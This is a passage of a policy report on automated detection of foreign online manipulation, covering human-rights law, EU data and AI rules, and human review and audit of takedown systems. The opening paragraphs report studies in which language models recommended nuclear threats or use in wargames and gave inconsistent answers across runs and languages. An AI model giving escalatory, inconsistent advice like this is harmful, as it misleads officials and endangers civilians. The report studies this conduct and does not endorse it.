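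This doesn't directly contradict Payne, because the two studies count different things. Payne counted games with at least one instance of nuclear use, and an average game involved about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the study designs. Payne's models were trying to beat an opponent whose earlier moves they could remember, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation with no opponent.

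Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. Nuclear threats or nuclear use made up 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. They also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) as evidence that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. An official who asks a model only once can't tell whether it would give the same advice if asked again or in another language.

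Few of these studies compare models with people. Rivera and colleagues note that human players in similar games tend to be more cautious. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *LLMs as Strategic Actors* by giving six models the same briefings and options as students at American universities. The best model matched 54% of the students' choices in the first round, but no model matched more than 33% in the second. The students also escalated in the second round, though moderately compared with the models. Some of the escalation in such games may therefore come from the exercise rather than the AI, though students aren't a good stand-in for experienced officials.

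The games show that a model's advice can change with a deadline, a few words in the instructions or chance. That matters if a ministry asks a language model to recommend a response to an influence campaign. But the games can't show how often a monitoring system's mistake would lead to a conflict, because none of the models had to decide whether a set of posts was hostile or who had written them, and no official reviewed the models' choices before they took effect. A more relevant experiment would give real officials a wrong attribution, with and without AI advice, and let them choose between silence, a private protest, an accusation and sanctions. Researchers could then count how many officials caught the error.

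### Reasons to expect restraint

Governments rarely respond to influence operations with force. The countermeasures the EEAS describes are sanctions, arrests, takedowns and public warnings. In Romania, the dispute over the annulled election went to the courts. Russia retaliated in kind over RT by targeting news outlets.

Research on cyber conflict has generally found that states seldom answer a cyberattack with military force, partly because the damage is usually temporary and the victim can keep quiet about it. They probably won't use force in response to most hostile posts either.

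Governments also have reasons to withhold an attribution they believe. According to Colley, naming the culprit can publicise an ineffective campaign, provoke accusations of censorship at home and annoy countries friendly with the accused. Decades of research on political communication suggest that foreign propaganda usually has limited effects, which makes a dramatic response harder to justify. A government can instead protest in private or disrupt the operation without announcing it.

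Better detection could also make rash responses less likely. If nobody knows who is behind a frightening online campaign, ministers may blame the state they usually suspect. Software that quickly traced the posts to a cryptocurrency scam or a local party would remove the reason to accuse that state. If software finishes in an hour what used to take analysts a week, ministers gain most of a week to check the result, provided they don't simply act sooner.

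These are good reasons to doubt that a false alert about an influence campaign would start a war by itself, but they are weaker when the states involved are already close to fighting. During the clashes between India and Pakistan in May 2025, officials ordered thousands of accounts blocked within days. In such a crisis, a false report that the other side had begun a coordinated campaign to spread panic could look like preparation for an attack. The governments that showed restraint in the past also took days or weeks to respond, so their restraint is weaker evidence of how states would behave if software made most of the early decisions.

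None of this evidence shows that an automated judgement about an information threat has caused a real escalation. Outsiders would struggle to recognise such a case because governments seldom publish the alerts behind their accusations.

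## What does the law permit?

A false alert can lead a state to silence someone even if it never worsens a conflict. When a state has a post removed, it interferes with the author's freedom of expression. Human-rights law limits when a state may do this, whether an official or a program chose the post. The European Convention on Human Rights sets these limits for 46 countries, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights sets similar ones for most of the world, including Russia and India. China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it.

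### The human-rights test

A restriction on speech has to pass a test that European courts apply in much the same way under the Convention and under the EU's own Charter of Fundamental Rights. The General Court of the European Union's *RT France v Council of the European Union* (2022) sets it out in detail. In simplified form, a court asks:

- Does the restriction have a basis in law? The law has to be precise enough for people to foresee, with legal advice if they need it, what may follow from their words.
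- Does it have a legitimate aim, such as national security or public safety?
- Is it necessary? If several measures would work, the government has to choose the least restrictive.
- Is it proportionate? The harm it does must not outweigh the benefit.

Suppose that two weeks before an election, a local news page posts a video in which residents say the army has stored ammunition next to their school. A ministry's classifier gives it a score of 0.93 because 40 accounts shared it within ten minutes and its wording resembles that of a known Russian campaign. An automatic link to the platform removes the video four minutes later.

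The ministry would easily show a legitimate aim, since protecting an election or the position of troops counts as one. It would struggle to meet the other requirements. If the law lets it remove "harmful information" without defining the term, the page's editor could not have known that the video was unlawful. Nor could the editor have foreseen that 40 strangers would share it quickly enough to push it over a secret threshold.

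Whether removal was necessary depends on what the video says and whether it is true, which the classifier didn't examine. To decide whether a statement justifies violence, the European Court of Human Rights looks at the words, their delivery and their context. It also strongly protects speech on matters of public interest, and ammunition beside a school is clearly one. The army could have denied the story, or the platform could have added a label while someone called the school. Removing the video for the last two weeks of a campaign is also hard to remedy afterwards. If most of the classifier's flags are wrong, as in the Moldovan example, the ministry can hardly argue that acting on each one without review is proportionate.

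A different automated takedown could be lawful. Suppose a statute bans false information about where and when to vote, and an official has checked a notice announcing that a polling station has closed and found it to be forged. Software then removes exact copies of the notice, tells each person who posted one why, and sends any complaint to a person who answers the same day. Here too, no person approves each removal, but the law defines the offence and a person has judged the content.

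### Why emergency powers fit hybrid conflict badly

Article 15 of the European Convention lets a government suspend, or "derogate from", some of its duties in wartime or in another public emergency "threatening the life of the nation". It can do so only as far as the situation strictly requires, and it must tell the Council of Europe, the 46-country organisation behind the Convention, what it has done and why. The Covenant has a similar rule and also requires the government to officially proclaim the emergency. Ukraine declared martial law after Russia's invasion in February 2022 and gave notice that it was derogating from several rights, including freedom of expression.

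A country that faces cloned voices, damaged cables and hacked ministries will find it harder to derogate. Hostile states keep such attacks below the level of open war partly so that their targets won't treat them as war. Few governments declare an emergency in response, and they can't derogate without declaring one. The hostility may also last for decades, while derogation is supposed to cover exceptional periods.

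The European Court of Human Rights has been fairly lenient about what counts as an emergency. In *A. and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), it accepted Britain's claim that the terrorist threat after the attacks of 11 September 2001 was an emergency, even though al-Qaeda had not yet attacked Britain when the government derogated from the European Convention on Human Rights. It also noted that its case law had never explicitly required an emergency to be temporary. It still ruled against Britain, because the government had detained only foreign nationals without trial when some of the threat came from British citizens. A government might therefore persuade the court that a sustained hybrid campaign is an emergency, and still lose because its takedown system removed far more content than the emergency required.

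### The ban on RT France

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has no derogation clause, so the EU's ban on Russian state broadcasters had to pass the ordinary test for limiting rights, even though the ban was a response to a full-scale war.

On 1 March 2022, five days after the invasion began, the Council of the EU prohibited anyone from distributing RT France and several sister channels in the EU by cable, satellite or internet. RT France sued a week later. The General Court dismissed the case on 27 July, for these reasons:

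| Condition | Why the ban met it, according to the court |
|---|---|
| Basis in law | The EU treaties allow sanctions, and an outlet funded by the Russian state could foresee them if it gave the invasion large-scale support |
| Respect for the essence of free expression | The ban was due to expire on 31 July 2022 unless the Council renewed it, and RT France could still do research and interviews and sell programmes for use outside the EU |
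| Legitimate aim | The EU wanted to protect public order and security and to press Russia to end the war |
| Necessity | Banning only certain content was practically impossible on a rolling news channel, and warning banners would have had limited effect |
| Proportionality | Stopping propaganda for an illegal war mattered more than the broadcaster's losses |

The court required a "sufficiently concrete, precise and consistent" body of evidence and checked two claims. To show that Russia's leaders controlled the channel, the Council cited the channel's funding, almost all of which came from the Russian state budget through a parent association. It also cited the RT group's editor-in-chief, who had spoken of using RT as an "information arm" against the West in wartime. RT France said it was editorially independent but could not name any law or public act that guaranteed this.

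The Council's evidence of what the channel had done was all public and predated the ban. It consisted of articles from before the invasion and broadcasts from the invasion's first four days, which the judges examined at length. Many guests called the invasion defensive, and the presenters rarely challenged them.

Software could now transcribe four days of television and find such passages in minutes. But the finding of state control was based on ownership records and public statements, which posting patterns can't replace.

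In *RT France v. Council*, Ó Fathaigh and Voorhoof (2022) call the judgment arguably a "deeply-problematic" application of the law. Baade argues in *EU Sanctions Against Propaganda for War* that only the international ban on war propaganda can justify the measure. The Covenant requires states to prohibit such propaganda by law, and the General Court read this as covering repeated statements in support of an ongoing illegal war. If Baade is right, the judgment does little to support a government that wants to ban an outlet for lying about a candidate in peacetime. The court's own reasoning was broader, but it also relied heavily on the "extraordinary context" of the invasion.

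Because of the urgency, the court also excused the Council from hearing RT France before imposing the ban. The case was the first that the court's Grand Chamber decided under an expedited procedure, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Grand Chamber of the General Court dismisses RT France’s application* (2022). The decision still took nearly five months, and by then the ban had only four days left.

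The Council kept renewing the ban on broadcasting RT's content. More than four years later, German prosecutors were pursuing three people who had posted videos from RT's German channel on a free website funded by donations. The ban applies to "operators", and the German court wasn't sure whether the three qualified. In July 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled that anyone responsible for making the banned content available can be an operator, however little they post and whether or not they earn money from it (*The prohibition on broadcasting content from the channel Russia Today applies also*, 2026). The 2022 judgment relied heavily on the ban being "temporary", a description that now looks strained.

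A ban on a named source is the easiest kind of speech rule to automate, because a program only has to recognise RT's footage and doesn't have to judge whether a claim is true. Like other matching software, however, it would also catch critical reports that quote the footage.

### Notice, reasons and appeal under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act relies on other laws to define illegal content. It regulates how authorities and platforms handle that content, and it treats official orders differently from platforms' own decisions.

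An authority that orders a removal must cite the law, explain why the item is illegal, identify the item precisely and say how to challenge the order. The platform must then tell the user about the order. When a platform removes a post on its own initiative, because it thinks the post is illegal or breaks its rules, it must give the user its reasons and disclose whether it used software to find the post or make the decision. Users have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. They can also go to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe, or to court.

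Under these rules, a platform can let software remove a post on its own, but a person must be involved in deciding any complaint about the removal. If the user doesn't complain, no person has to be involved, and a witness to a battle may be unable to complain. The rules also don't ensure that users learn of government referrals. A platform that acts on a referral usually relies on its own rules, and it has to name whoever reported the post only where this is strictly necessary. A user could therefore receive a full statement of reasons and never learn that a ministry had reported the post. In India, Meta withholds that information even when the request was a formal notice.

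The Act also has a crisis mechanism, which the EU added after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It applies when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. If a board of national regulators recommends it, the European Commission can then require platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess how their services contribute to the threat and to take measures against it. The requirement lasts up to three months, and the Commission can extend it by up to three more.

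The mechanism suits hybrid conflict better than derogation does, because nobody has to declare war or suspend rights. But it is much weaker than its name suggests. Each platform chooses its own measures, so the Commission can't use the mechanism to order the deletion of a particular post. A cautious platform might still respond by lowering the thresholds at which its classifiers remove posts, and the extra wrongful removals would then look like the company's own decisions.

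### Data protection and a Lithuanian detection system

A government that monitors posts without removing any still processes information about the people who wrote them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to this processing even when the posts are public.

Mykolas Romeris University's *Scientific Research Report on Personal Data Protection and GDPR Compliance* (2026) assesses a real project, AICP-FIMI, against these rules. A group led by the private company Acrux Cyber Services is developing this Lithuanian platform to spot foreign manipulation during elections. It would collect public posts, analyse their political content and emotional tone, and map who interacts with whom. It would then give accounts risk scores and alert authorities and election monitors.

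The university is itself a partner in the project, so its conclusion carries some weight: the platform must not go into operation as things stand. It lists 22 gaps, seven of them critical. These are the most important for a government:

| GDPR rule | Problem |
|---|---|
| Processing needs a legal basis | People can't consent to monitoring they don't know about, and no Lithuanian law clearly authorises a private company to do this work |
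| Data revealing political opinions have special protection | The software has to analyse political content to find political manipulation |
| Data about criminal offences need official control or specific legal authority | Manipulation may be a crime in some countries, including Lithuania, so a high risk score may amount to a suspicion of crime |
| People have a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing | An analyst may approve whatever the score suggests |

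The university recommends a dedicated law for the first two problems, and the third would also need explicit authority in law. A public agency in another country may already have such a law. France, for example, authorised data collection by its agency Viginum through a decree. The company could rely on "legitimate interest" while it is doing research, but the university calls even that basis fragile, because people can't object to profiling they don't know about.

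The rule on automated decisions bears most directly on delegation. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The university applies this to the platform, arguing that if analysts routinely follow the score, the decision is automated even if a human signs off on it. The rule would probably cover the earlier example of analysts with 43 seconds per recommendation, provided the decision had a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Removing a candidate's account probably would have such an effect, but placing an anonymous account on a reading list might not.

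The university's reasoning looks weak on the GDPR exception that lets others process political opinions people have "manifestly made public". The report dismisses this exception by citing a judgment from a Latvian case about drivers' penalty points. Someone who openly posts support for a party has arguably made that opinion public. That argument doesn't clearly cover opinions that software infers from whose posts a person shares, and the platform would infer many of these. Even if the exception applied, the company would still need a legal basis for the monitoring as a whole.

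The report also rates discrimination against Lithuania's Russian speakers as a critical risk. Language software may work worse on their posts, and they are already more likely to come under political suspicion. The report therefore calls for Acrux to compare the system's performance across groups before launch.

### What the AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, whose makers and users must meet standards for accuracy, documentation and human oversight. But the Act doesn't apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a public body or a private company runs them. The current wording is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

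The word "exclusively" matters. *Recital 24*, an explanatory passage on artificialintelligenceact.eu, makes clear that an intelligence agency's system comes under the Act if police also use it to investigate crime. A tool used both to protect elections and to hunt spies would probably be covered too.

Nor does the exclusion switch off other law. Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, points out that the GDPR has its own national-security exclusion, but that the EU's highest court has confined it to purely governmental activity. On her reading, data-protection law still applies if private companies first collected the data, and most social media data starts out with a private company. The same detector could therefore face quite different rules:

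| Who uses the detector | AI Act | EU data-protection law |
|---|---|---|
| An intelligence service, on data it gathered without any private company | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| An intelligence service, on data that platforms first collected | Doesn't apply | Applies, on Vogiatzoglou's reading |
| An intelligence service and the police | Applies | Applies |
| An election authority | Applies | Applies |

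The European Convention covers all four in its member countries, but it works mainly through complaints after the fact, and people can't complain about monitoring they don't know about. In the top two rows, the AI Act doesn't require anyone to test the detector's accuracy or to put a trained person in charge of it. National law may require this, but it varies, as does what each country counts as national security. Vogiatzoglou notes that the court distinguishes a threat to national security from a lesser threat to public security mainly by how serious and immediate it is. A hybrid campaign that continues at a low level for years and intensifies before elections could be either.

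Even when the Act applies to a detector, it may change little unless the detector also counts as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes some law-enforcement tools and systems meant to influence how people vote. A program that looks for foreign bots doesn't obviously belong to either group. The university's data-protection report concludes that AICP-FIMI is probably high-risk, partly on the grounds that the list covers deepfake detection, but that category appeared only in an early draft of the Act. A companion study, Mykolas Romeris University's *Regulatory Mapping and Related Analysis*, concludes more cautiously that the classification depends on the system's purpose, its users and what they do with the results. A civilian ministry could therefore run a detector that is covered by the Act but subject to few of its duties.

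In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act to delay the rules for this list of high-risk uses by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. Systems already in service by then are normally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A ministry that bought a high-risk detector today could therefore use it for more than three and a half years before the rules applied.

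The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence also lets countries exclude activities "related to" protecting their national security interests, which is broader wording than the AI Act's "exclusively". Those activities must still respect international human-rights law and the country's own democratic institutions, but the exclusion frees security services from the treaty's more specific duties, such as keeping records that would let people challenge a decision. The treaty doesn't cover national defence at all.

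The EU ratified the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, before it takes effect. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* gives no date of entry into force for the EU.

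### Government pressure on platforms in the United States

In the United States, the First Amendment restricts the government, while a private platform may remove almost anything it likes. Officials may tell a platform that a post is false or ask it to take the post down, but they may not use threats to make a private company suppress speech. In *NRA v. Vullo* (May 2024), a unanimous Supreme Court said that officials violate the First Amendment when a company could reasonably understand their conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's tone, the official's power over the company, and how the company reacted.

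*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month later, could have shown how this applies to disinformation. Two states and five social media users argued that the White House, the FBI and other agencies had pushed platforms to suppress posts about Covid-19 and elections. Lower courts largely agreed and restricted officials' contacts with the companies. The Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs six to three without deciding whether officials had coerced anyone. It said the plaintiffs had not shown that the government had probably caused a particular restriction on their posts and was likely to cause another. Platforms had started restricting similar posts before officials contacted them, and often used their own judgement.

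An automatic link like the one between Meta and India's Sahyog portal would make causation much easier to prove. If a log shows that an agency submitted a post at 10:02 and the platform's software removed it at 10:03, the company can't say that it decided independently. The user would still need to obtain the log, and to show coercion if the company had volunteered for the link.

Since *Murthy*, a federal appeals court has used the same reasoning to lift an order that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and others had won over alleged pressure on platforms. In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal officials not to take part in unconstitutional censorship. Nine months later his attorney general, Pam Bondi, said publicly that Apple had removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, after her department demanded it. Her statement supplied the link between request and result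 that was missing in *Murthy*. The app's developer sued in December 2025.

The First Amendment would also make an American version of the RT ban hard to defend. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office in writing before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. In January 2025 the Court upheld the law forcing the sale of TikTok, but it relied on China's potential access to Americans' data and avoided the argument that China might manipulate what Americans see.

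### Manipulative but legal

Detection systems look for much that none of these rules prohibit. FIMI is mostly legal, and according to the university's mapping study, coordinated political activity isn't inherently unlawful either. A system can therefore correctly identify a manipulative campaign without finding any unlawful posts.

| What the software finds | Is it illegal in the EU? | What a government can do |
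|---|---|---|
| A repost of a banned RT broadcast | Yes | Order its removal |
| An advertisement that a foreign government paid for in the last three months before an election | Generally yes, under EU rules on political advertising | Penalise the seller and stop the advertisement |
| Fake accounts praising a real politician | Usually not, but most platforms forbid them | Tell the platform, which decides |
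| A false story about a new tax | Usually not | Publish a correction |
| Local people repeating a Russian argument they believe | No | Argue back |

This also changes what an accuracy figure means. Suppose a system flags 1,000 posts as manipulative and is right about 900 of them. If 10% of those 900 break a law and none of the other 100 do, the system's precision is 90% for manipulation and 9% for illegality. If a ministry ordered the removal of all 1,000 posts, 910 of the orders would have no legal basis.

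A legislature could close the gap by making more manipulation illegal. A law can target conduct, such as hiding foreign payment, without restricting opinions. Britain's National Security Act 2023 created an offence of foreign interference, and its Online Safety Act requires platforms to deal with content that amounts to it. The offence covers certain kinds of conduct, including misrepresentation, when someone acts for a foreign power or intends to benefit one. Software can find a false identity or copied text, but proving who the operator was working for is as hard as in any other attribution.

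## What oversight would keep these systems within legal and democratic limits?

Lawmakers who worry about automated decisions usually require a person to check them. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies that prescribe human oversight, including the EU's data-protection rules. The requirement protects people only if reviewers usually notice the machine's mistakes.

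### How often do people catch a machine's mistakes?

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias causes two kinds of error. An analyst may approve a wrong recommendation, or may overlook a hostile channel because the software didn't flag it. Most experiments on AI advice in national-security decisions have focused on wrong approvals.

The largest of these, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. After five practice rounds, each person saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, they then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst that was randomly right or wrong, and they could change their answer. They did so in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the modelled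 chance of switching was 20% for people who knew least about AI, peaked at 25% for those who knew a little more, and fell to 16% for those who knew most. These figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure how much people defer to advice but not how much harm that does.

A follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), measured the harm more directly. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the first study. It compared them only on the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. When the advice was wrong, the modelled chance of following it was 8% for the cadets and 18% for the public. Training may explain the gap, but the cadets took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar,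 and fewer than half of those invited took part.

The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. That is sensible if the description is true, but an agency that tells its staff a tool is 99.995% accurate should expect them to challenge it less.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. Judging by the number of trials, this figure seems to include rounds in which a person's first answer already matched the advice and there was nothing to change, so it may not show strong distrust of AI.

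Professional experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

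The cadets may have done so much better partly because they had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. *Trusting the Tool* summarises other research that found this order reduces over-reliance. The radiologists' task was also harder to check, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* says that people defer more as checking gets harder. This suggests that over-reliance could be a problem in attribution, where checking can take weeks.

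Newer experiments test whether people catch the kinds of mistake that language models make. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people compared emissions figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, with the tables in company reports. The researchers wrote the AI's answers themselves to control the errors. Participants caught 82% of the spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, but only 31% of the errors that took an understanding of the rules to spot. A reviewer in a ministry might correct a wrong date in a briefing but miss that the software had presented a quotation as an endorsement.

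Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants didn't help. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, but the researchers measured attitudes for fewer than half of the participants.

Reviewers can also make a system look better than it is. *Just Put a Human in the Loop* (2025) tested this with 410 people who labelled texts, some of whom saw suggestions from a language model. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but made them more confident and pulled their labels towards the model's. On some categories, the model's F1 was as much as 0.56 higher when scored against these labels than against labels from people who worked without suggestions. A ministry that treats its analysts' approvals as proof of accuracy would overrate its system in the same way.

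### Can a review requirement make things worse?

Green argues that if people can't reliably catch errors, requiring them to try makes a flawed system look safe and lets the agency and its supplier blame a junior employee when something goes wrong. An analyst who has 43 seconds for each recommendation could easily be blamed for errors they had little time to catch.

Green's proposal keeps human review but requires an agency to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and to provide evidence that the planned review works. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had seen the explanation and a democratic body had approved it.

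Public approval is harder to arrange for a system that a hostile state wants to evade, though a parliamentary committee could examine the sensitive parts in private. The evidence on human review is more mixed than Green's critique suggests. Automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and the cadets rejected most of the wrong advice they received. An agency can therefore make human review more likely to catch errors through how it designs the task and interface and assigns accountability.

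### What reviewers need

Reviewers need enough time. At the reported Indian rate of one order every 68 seconds, with ten minutes for each order, the number of reviewers at work at any moment would have to be:

600 seconds ÷ 68 seconds ≈ 8.8

Over 24 hours, that is about 212 hours of work, or 30 people working seven hours each. With a five-day week, the government would need about 42 reviewers, plus cover for holidays. That is a small team for a country of India's size, so cost is a poor reason to leave the orders unchecked.

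Ten minutes is enough to review an obvious scam, but some orders would take longer. If one order in ten needed four hours, the daily team would grow from 30 people to about 100. Checking every copy that Meta's software restricted in India in the first half of 2026 would take more than 700 people a day, so it makes more sense to review each original and a random sample of the copies.

Reviewers also need evidence that doesn't come from the software, and a language model's fluent explanation is a poor substitute. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes research in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while citing sources was associated with less over-reliance. Reviewers should therefore see the original post, its context and any ownership records, and write down a first judgement before they see the software's score.

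They also need the authority to refuse, and refusing mustn't be harder or riskier for them than approving. Beck and colleagues found that people rejected fewer AI answers when they had to type in a correction for each one they rejected. Overall accuracy didn't fall, because people also rejected fewer correct answers by mistake. But in a takedown unit, requiring a written reason only for refusals would push staff towards approval. Managers could require a reason for either decision, and judge staff on both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals, so that nobody feels safer approving everything. Platform reviewers need similar protection, which they lack if the company risks its legal immunity each time they refuse an order.

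An agency can test its reviewers by adding known errors to their queue. If they approve 60 of 100 planted errors, they catch 40% of errors of that kind. This would supply some of the evidence that Green wants before an agency adopts a system. The planted errors would have to include difficult ones, or the test would measure only how well reviewers spot obvious errors.

Having a second AI review the first one's decisions would save time, but the second AI can inherit the first one's mistakes. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence. Suppressing the influence of such claims also removed some helpful corrections. It might be safer to have the second AI judge the case before it sees the first verdict, then send any disagreement to a person.

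### France's Viginum

The French agency Viginum, which investigates foreign manipulation online, is one of the most developed examples of a detection service with written limits. Its pace allows real investigation. It documented 259 cases between its creation in 2021 and April 2026, or about one a week, according to *Contre les ingérences, pour un nouveau bouclier démocratique, français et européen !* (2026), a paper by HCSP, the government's strategy and planning office.

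A decree of July 2021 created the agency and defined foreign digital interference. A hearing record from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, quotes the definition, which has four conditions:

- A foreign state or another foreign entity is involved.
- Someone spreads the material artificially or automatically, on a massive scale and deliberately.
- The material contains claims of fact that are plainly inaccurate or misleading.
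- It could harm the fundamental interests of the nation.

All four have to apply, so a French citizen's false post about a vaccine falls outside the definition. Viginum's deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, said in an early 2025 interview (The Record, *Focus on Elon Musk’s algorithms, not his words, says France’s disinformation agency*) that the agency doesn't deal with domestic actors and isn't "the Ministry of Truth". She said the agency gives more weight to fake accounts and coordination than to what a story claims.

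However, Viginum has to investigate a campaign before it can tell whether it is foreign. Of the 259 cases, 174 were linked to foreign interference and 85 were not. The mandate limits what the agency may pursue, but analysts may still see domestic speech during an investigation. Rules on how soon they must delete it therefore matter as much as the definition of foreign interference.

A second decree, of December 2021, allows Viginum to process personal data automatically to identify foreign interference. The government consulted the data-protection authority before adopting it, according to Confrontations Europe (2024), a French think tank. Viginum's *Défis et opportunités de l'intelligence artificielle dans la lutte contre les manipulations* explains that the agency analyses publicly accessible content on online platforms. The decree gives the agency the kind of explicit legal basis that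 the Lithuanian detection project lacked. But a decree is an act of the government, so ministers could widen it without a vote in parliament.

Viginum has also published the code of some of its tools. One, called D3lta, looks for large-scale copying of text across accounts. Another runs ten detectors of AI-generated material at once, because each works only on certain platforms or types of content. Outsiders can test these tools, but they can't tell from the code how analysts use the results.

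Viginum investigates, but politicians decide whether to publish what it finds. Dhiver told The Record that publication is "always a political decision" and that ministers weigh the risk of giving a small campaign more attention. A mistaken match in Viginum's software therefore has to get past several people before it becomes a public accusation. But a government could publish findings that help it and withhold those that embarrass it.

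An ethics and scientific committee follows Viginum's operational work. A representative of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, chairs it, and its members include specialists in fields such as diplomacy. The committee sits under the SGDSN, the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security. Viginum is also part of the SGDSN, as the organisation chart in the secretariat's *Rapport d'activité 2024* shows. Under France's national strategy, the secretariat that houses both Viginum and its ethics committee also coordinates the country's response to information manipulation.

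Such a committee can spot problems that a court would see only years later, if at all. Its design doesn't show whether it has ever prevented an abuse. The best evidence would be a yearly count of its objections, with Viginum's response to each.

Parliament provides a separate check. In April 2026, two committees questioned the heads of the SGDSN and Viginum behind closed doors, and the assembly published a record of the session (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 68*, 2026). Three weeks later, the defence committee questioned Dhiver in a session open to the press. In June, Viginum also published a report on interference in that March's municipal elections. Dhiver told IRIS (2026), a French research institute, that the report covered four operations, two of them by known pro-Russian groups. These hearings and reports give voters some basis for judgment, though mostly after the event.

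### Who decides, and when?

Other governments could follow France in separating the job of detecting threats from the job of deciding what to do about them. A unit that finds threats has an interest in finding many of them, so it shouldn't also decide what to remove. But separation does little if the deciding official sees only the unit's summary. The official needs access to the evidence and to someone outside the unit who can explain it.

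A government could require an independent body's approval before taking actions that are hard to undo. For instance, a judge might have to agree before the state permanently blocks a news site. Approval takes time, which is a serious problem when a false report about a polling station spreads on election day. A temporary hold that lapses unless the judge confirms it would cover most such cases.

More seriously, the approval may become a formality. One overseer raised this concern in *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026), a survey of intelligence oversight bodies by the European think tank Interface. Agencies in the overseer's country need a court's approval to acquire data about nationals, but the overseer thought it was fairly easy for agencies to convince the court that they had chosen the least intrusive option. A court that hears only the agency's side has little reason to doubt it. The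 government could appoint a lawyer to argue for the person whose data is sought, and the court could publish how many requests it refuses.

### Logs and audits

Nobody can investigate a wrong decision without a record of it. A useful log would contain the item, the software version, the score the software gave, the threshold, the evidence the reviewer opened, the time the reviewer spent and the final decision. The log would also hold information about many people, most of whom had done nothing wrong, and would be an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service. An agency should therefore keep the log separate from its monitoring system, restrict who can search it for people by name, and delete entries once the time for appeals and audits has passed.

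An audit turns the log into an error rate. Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 removal orders at random and finds that 120 were wrongful, or 12%. The margin of error, at 95% confidence, is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of wrongful orders in the sample and n is the sample size. With p = 0.12 and n = 1,000, the margin is about two percentage points, so the true share is probably between 10% and 14%. For a sample of this size, the margin is largest, at about three points, when half the orders are wrongful.

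The size of the whole system hardly affects how many cases auditors need to sample. One order every 68 seconds is about 464,000 a year, and auditors could still estimate from a sample of 1,000 that roughly 46,000 to 65,000 of the year's orders were wrongful. If each case took an hour, seven auditors could review the sample in about a month.

Several mistakes could ruin the audit:

- The agency might choose the sample. The auditor has to draw it from the complete log.
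- The auditors might see the software's score or the first reviewer's decision, which would pull them towards agreement. They should judge the orders blind.
- The sample might contain too few cases from a minority. If only 50 of the 1,000 orders concern posts in one language, the margin for that language could be as large as 14 points. The auditor should draw a larger separate sample for it.
- The auditors might apply a bad law faithfully, and so find almost no errors in a censor's work.

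An audit of orders also can't find hostile posts that the system missed. These are so rare among unflagged posts that auditors would need a very large random sample to find enough of them. Auditors could instead test the system on planted accounts or on campaigns that investigators found by other means.

The hardest problem is that auditors may disagree about which orders are wrongful. Two people could judge each order separately, and a third could settle their disagreements. If the first two disagree on a large share of the orders, the rule is probably too vague for software to apply.

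### Notice, publication and expiry

People who are notified of a decision can challenge it, and their complaints may reveal errors that an audit missed. The Digital Services Act already gives many European users the reasons for a decision and a way to appeal it. The state can explain which law it applied without revealing which signals led it to the account. This addresses the main argument against notice, which is that it helps hostile operators learn what gave them away.

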